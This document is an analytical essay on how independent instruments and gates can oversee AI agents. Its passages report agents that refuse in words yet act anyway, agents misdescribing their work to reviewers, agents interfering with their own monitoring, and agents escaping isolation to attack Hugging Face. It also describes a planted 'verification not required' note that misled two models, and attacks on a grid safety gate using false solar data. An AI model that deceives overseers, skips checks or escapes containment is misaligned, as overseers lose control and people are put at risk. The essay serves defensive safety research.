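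Such a gate can't measure every voltage, so it estimates voltages from a few sensors, load forecasts and the output that solar plants report through online services. The agent relies on the same estimates, so false solar data can cause the agent to propose an unsafe change and the gate to approve it.

Software that looks for bad data compares each reading with what the other readings imply, but it has little to compare a solar plant's report with. For a typical plant in the simulation, overstating the reported power by 100 kilowatts would shift the estimate by about 99 kilowatts and leave a discrepancy of only 1 kilowatt. When an attacker falsified the solar data, the gate approved 95% of the unsafe requests. Without the attack, it would have rejected nearly all of them.

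A coding agent that misunderstands its task will often describe the result wrongly too, and its description can influence the person who checks the work. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed a generic AI developer that uses coding agents internally and whose reviewers receive the agent's explanation together with the code. The researchers argue that even a careful reviewer will tend to confirm the explanation instead of judging the code afresh. They did not measure this effect, but if it occurs, human reviewers are less independent than they appear on an organization chart.

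Statements of intention can also be wrong. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) asked seven models to delete a patient's record "just for fun". Six refused in words, but four of them then used their tools anyway. In one published example the agent wrote code to remove the record, and the researchers saw similar unsafe attempts from more than one model. The scoring counted any tool call as a violation, even opening the file, so the four may not all have tried to delete the record. The models were also old, such as GPT-4o, and each had only one attempt at this task under the same conditions. Still, a refusal was weak evidence of what these agents would do next. The experiment can't show whether they intended to refuse and then drifted, or whether the refusal never affected their actions.

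### Whether there is another path to the quantity

The grid offers another path, through customers' smart meters. Xia designed a second gate that reads the voltage at the four points where the request should raise it most. It applies the ordinary checks and then approves the request only if, at each of those points,

meter reading + predicted rise ≤ 105%

Suppose the true voltage at one point is 104%, an attacker has lowered the estimate to 103%, and the request would add 1.5 percentage points. The ordinary gate predicts 104.5% and approves the request, while the second gate predicts 105.5% and rejects it. Any violation that gets past the second gate at a metered point can be no larger than the meter's error plus the error in the predicted rise.

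The gate can also carry out a quarter or half of the request as a trial and compare the measured rise with the predicted one. This helps when the computer model of the grid is wrong. The table compares several versions of the gate.

| What the gate relies on | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests rejected without an attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared estimate, with tests for bad data | 95% | 3% |
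| The same, with a safety margin of 0.5 points | 71% | 51% |
| The same, with a safety margin of 1 point | 22% | 100% |
| Solar plants' voltages, read a second time | 82% | 18% |
| Smart meters, to see whether they agree with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Smart meters, in the formula above, with a trial step | 3% | 22% |

Every safe request in the study was within 1 point of the limit. The last gate almost never rejects requests further from the limit, so the right-hand column overstates how often it would reject safe requests on an ordinary day.

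How the gate uses the meters matters as much as having them. Comparing the readings with the estimate caught fewer attacks because the attacker could change the estimate by less than the meters' error. Including the readings in the estimate didn't work well either, because the false solar data outweighed them. At the same rate of false rejections, a gate that included the readings in the estimate approved 32% of unsafe requests, compared with 8% for one that used the formula.

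The meters were less independent when the grid's records were wrong. Local grids carry power on three wires, called phases, and records sometimes list a solar plant on the wrong one. With this error, the ordinary gate approved 42% of unsafe requests and the meter-based gate approved 12%. The same records list each meter's phase, so one mistake can corrupt both the prediction and the interpretation of the reading.

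A company can measure some of a coding agent's results independently, such as whether tests pass, which files changed and whether data left the network. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, would put most of the effort into this kind of external check. They consider aligning an opaque model with human goals intractable, and want developers to concentrate on "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI". Under their approach, engineers treat the model as an untrusted component, check its actions from outside, and use several layers of defence so that no single failure causes an accident.

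An earlier paper by Bloomfield and Rushby, *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), explains why outside checks can work without much knowledge of the model. They point out that a few measurements of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity are enough to judge the state of a reactor core. Engineers define a region in which the system is safe and install a simple guard to keep it there, much as the Simplex architecture does for a car. Voltage limits define such a region for the grid, and they apply regardless of why the agent makes a request.

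The approach is harder to apply to a general-purpose agent. Engineers need to know what a system is for and where it will operate before they can list its hazards, and for a general-purpose model neither is fixed until someone deploys it. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that correctness is hard to specify or check when an agent can do almost anything a person does at a computer, and that the guard may need AI of its own, which brings back the problem of correlated errors. A different kind of guard probably makes the system safer, but it is hard to say by how much.

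Bloomfield and Rushby's position is convincing where a company can name the outcomes it wants to prevent. An agent without the password to a customer database can't delete it, whatever the agent intends. Their advice to stop trying to align models is less convincing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had got around the isolation meant to contain them, so the kind of outside defence that Bloomfield and Rushby favour had failed. Better barriers might have held, but agents less inclined to attack would have tried to get past them less often, so alignment can be worth pursuing alongside barriers even if both are imperfect.

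No independent instrument measures an AI agent's intentions directly. Investigators can observe a model's behaviour in many situations, read its chain of thought or apply a probe to its activations, but they still have to infer its intentions from this evidence. For example, the probe for unauthorized actions appeared to track whether an agent believed it had permission. An agent can knowingly break a rule for many reasons, so that belief alone does not establish what it intended.

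### Whether testing can establish a failure rate

Xia could count the gate's mistakes because the simulation recorded the true voltages, which neither the agent nor the gate had access to. But the 3% figure applies only to the attacks in that test. When the attacker could study the meter-based gate and choose an attack to suit it, the gate approved 87% of unsafe requests.

The computer model calculated the predicted rise starting from the output that each solar plant reported. The attacker exploited this by reporting that a plant was already running near full power, which made the model predict too small a rise. Xia fixed this by starting from the export cap that the operator had set. The attacker could falsify the plant's report but not the operator's setting, so the command was the safer input here, whereas at Three Mile Island the command was poor evidence of the valve's position.

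After the fix, the attack chosen for this gate got 20% of unsafe requests through, compared with 11% for an attack designed for the ordinary gate on the same cases. The attacker had only 18 candidate attacks to choose from, so a wider search might find a better one. Engineers can use a pressure sensor's failure rate from last year's records because corrosion doesn't adapt to the sensor's design. Attackers do adapt, so a failure rate measured under attack is valid only for the attacks that someone has tried.

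A company can test the monitor on its coding agents by planting violations and counting how many the monitor catches. If it catches all *n* of them, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Showing that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 violations therefore takes about 3,000 planted violations without a miss, and they have to resemble real ones.

The result can also go out of date. Carlucci and colleagues describe how a new model may replace an old one overnight while the monitors are still set for its predecessor. Other changes are slower. Staff grant exceptions to access rules, remove alerts that have never caught anything, and send more code to the same number of reviewers. Each decision may be reasonable, but the same pressure to work faster and deal with fewer alerts weakens all the safeguards together, a common-cause failure that develops over months.

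The researchers based their description of the developer on public documents and had no operating data, so they can't say how often any of this happens. They recommend that companies track figures that would reveal it, such as the time from an alert to a response, the amount of agent-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of access exceptions. An auditor would see the full figures, while the public would see a summary containing less information useful to attackers.

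An instrument with a poor or uncertain failure rate can still be useful alongside a person. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, makes this case against a study that judged AI models unsafe for laboratory work because they failed to identify more than 70% of hazards. If a researcher misses 20% of hazards and an AI assistant misses 30%, Radpour calculates that the two together miss only

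0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, or 6%

Multiplying the miss rates is valid only if the researcher's and the assistant's errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.5, both would miss about 15% of the hazards, so the gain over the researcher alone would be much smaller. The assistant could also make the researcher less careful. Even with independent errors, the benefit would disappear if the researcher began to miss two-thirds of the hazards, since 0.67 × 0.3 is about 0.2. Radpour recognizes this danger and offers the figures as projections, not measurements.

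Extra warnings can hide the important ones, so a false alarm can be more than the minor inconvenience Radpour treats it as. The operators at Three Mile Island had more than 100 alarms to deal with. The argument holds for an assistant that adds a manageable number of warnings to a check that people still carry out in full. It does not support dropping that check or taking the assistant's silence as evidence that all is well.

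A detector of intentions is much harder to test, because researchers can count its mistakes only on models whose intentions they already know. They can train a model to pursue a hidden goal, but, as with the sleeper agents, a detector that finds deliberately trained goals may miss goals that arose by accident, and its failure rate for those would remain unknown.

### Whether the agent can affect the instrument

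The grid agent has no control over the smart meters, and it can't approve its own request because the gate runs outside it. An agent that decides for itself whether to check the meters has more influence. Xia tested this with three Claude models, which could read the meters but had no gate to stop them. The models usually read the meters and approved no unsafe request in full, although Xia had expected them to fail as the ordinary gate did when the solar data were false.

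Xia then added a note, supposedly from the company managing the solar plants, saying that verification was not required. Claude Haiku 5.5 approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter, and Sonnet 5.5 approved one after reading meters in the wrong places. Opus 5.5 approved none. The meter-based gate would have blocked all three approvals because the note could not affect it.

In another test, Haiku and Sonnet could call the gate as a tool. They used it in at least 93% of episodes when it was optional, and making it compulsory did not reduce violations. Almost all of the remaining violations were requests that the gate had wrongly approved. Compulsory checking protects against agents that would otherwise skip the check, and an operator may not know in advance which agents those are.

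The premise is less secure for coding agents, because agents have sometimes interfered with their own monitoring. They can also weaken a check by doing their ordinary work. A coding agent writes tests and documentation that the company later uses to judge new code. Carlucci and colleagues warn that, over months, an agent's consistent mistakes could become part of the tests that should catch them. A company can reduce this risk by having people write some of the tests and preventing the agent from editing those.

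It is hard to make an instrument that measures an AI agent's intentions independent of the agent. The agent writes its own chain of thought, it may recognize a test, and retraining it can change what a probe's readings mean.

### Thresholds and the cost of stopping

The grid has an agreed limit of 105%. When the gate rejects a request to export more solar power, the caps stay as they are and some electricity is lost. With switching, doing nothing is not always clearly safe. If a line is overloaded, leaving a switch closed may damage equipment, but opening it may cut off a hospital. A gate for switching actions would therefore need a safe response for each kind of request. Xia's gate passes rejected requests to a human operator, who needs enough time to decide.

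For a coding agent, the right threshold depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose that wrongly stopping a legitimate action costs *C*, that allowing an unauthorized one costs *H*, and that the chance of the action being unauthorized is *p*. Stopping is cheaper on average when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*)

If a delay costs $200 and deleting data without a backup costs $20,000, stopping the agent is worthwhile once the chance of a violation exceeds about 1%. If a backup exists and restoring the data costs $300, the threshold rises to 40%. In the earlier example, a flag from a probe meant about an 8% chance of a violation, which would justify stopping the deletion only if there were no backup.

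However, stopping the agent may not bring its work to a safe state. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) develops mathematical safety guarantees for agents, assuming that a halt always leads to a safe state unless the harm has already happened. This assumption is reasonable for an agent that only makes proposals, but less so for one that has started other programs. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that those programs may keep running, and that some may start a new task when they stop receiving a regular signal from the agent. Someone has to disable that task before stopping the agent. If the records of what the agent started are incomplete, shutting everything down may also interrupt unrelated work.

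Undoing the agent's work is harder still. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving a copy of a file or database before an agent changes it, so that a company can restore the original. This works for the company's own data, but it can't undo a sent email or a payment. Restoring the agent itself to a saved point can also cause errors, because the agent may act on assumptions that no longer match the outside world, according to *Safe to Resume?* (2026). For example, an agent restored to a point before it paid a bill might pay the bill again.

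*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore calls for operators to be able to slow an agent down, pause it, isolate it or shut it down completely, depending on how serious the problem is. Whoever controls the environment where the agent runs should also be responsible for reversing its effects. For a coding agent, a company might begin by blocking new changes to shared software while letting the agent continue on a private copy, so that a false alarm would disrupt little of the agent's work.

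A stop can also come too late. At the developer that Carlucci and colleagues analysed, monitors review an agent's session after it ends, so a warning may arrive after the company has merged the code. A half-hour delay matters because an agent that makes one tool call every ten seconds would make 180 calls in that time.

Someone must also have the authority to act. The researchers found that AI developers' published safety frameworks name an official who can widen a model's internal use before a full audit, but nobody who can narrow it. Companies may have given someone that authority without disclosing it.

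Law and company policy are also incomplete on this point. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes a California bill, vetoed in 2024, that would have required developers to be able to shut down a model completely, with a caveat about critical infrastructure. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to halting further development at a critical level of capability until it has specified adequate safeguards, which is different from stopping an agent already at work. Microsoft's 2022 standard comes closer because it calls for teams to describe how they would turn off a feature and how long the change would take to reach every user.

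There is no agreed threshold for acting on evidence about a model's intentions, and no obvious safe state to put the model in. If investigators concluded that a model had a 30% chance of having a hostile goal, its developer could retrain it, withdraw it or limit what it may do. Retraining might remove the goal, or it might only teach the model to conceal it. Withdrawing the model is safer but gives up everything useful it does. Limiting its permissions reduces the harm it could cause whether or not the suspicion is correct, and the developer can check independently that the limits work.
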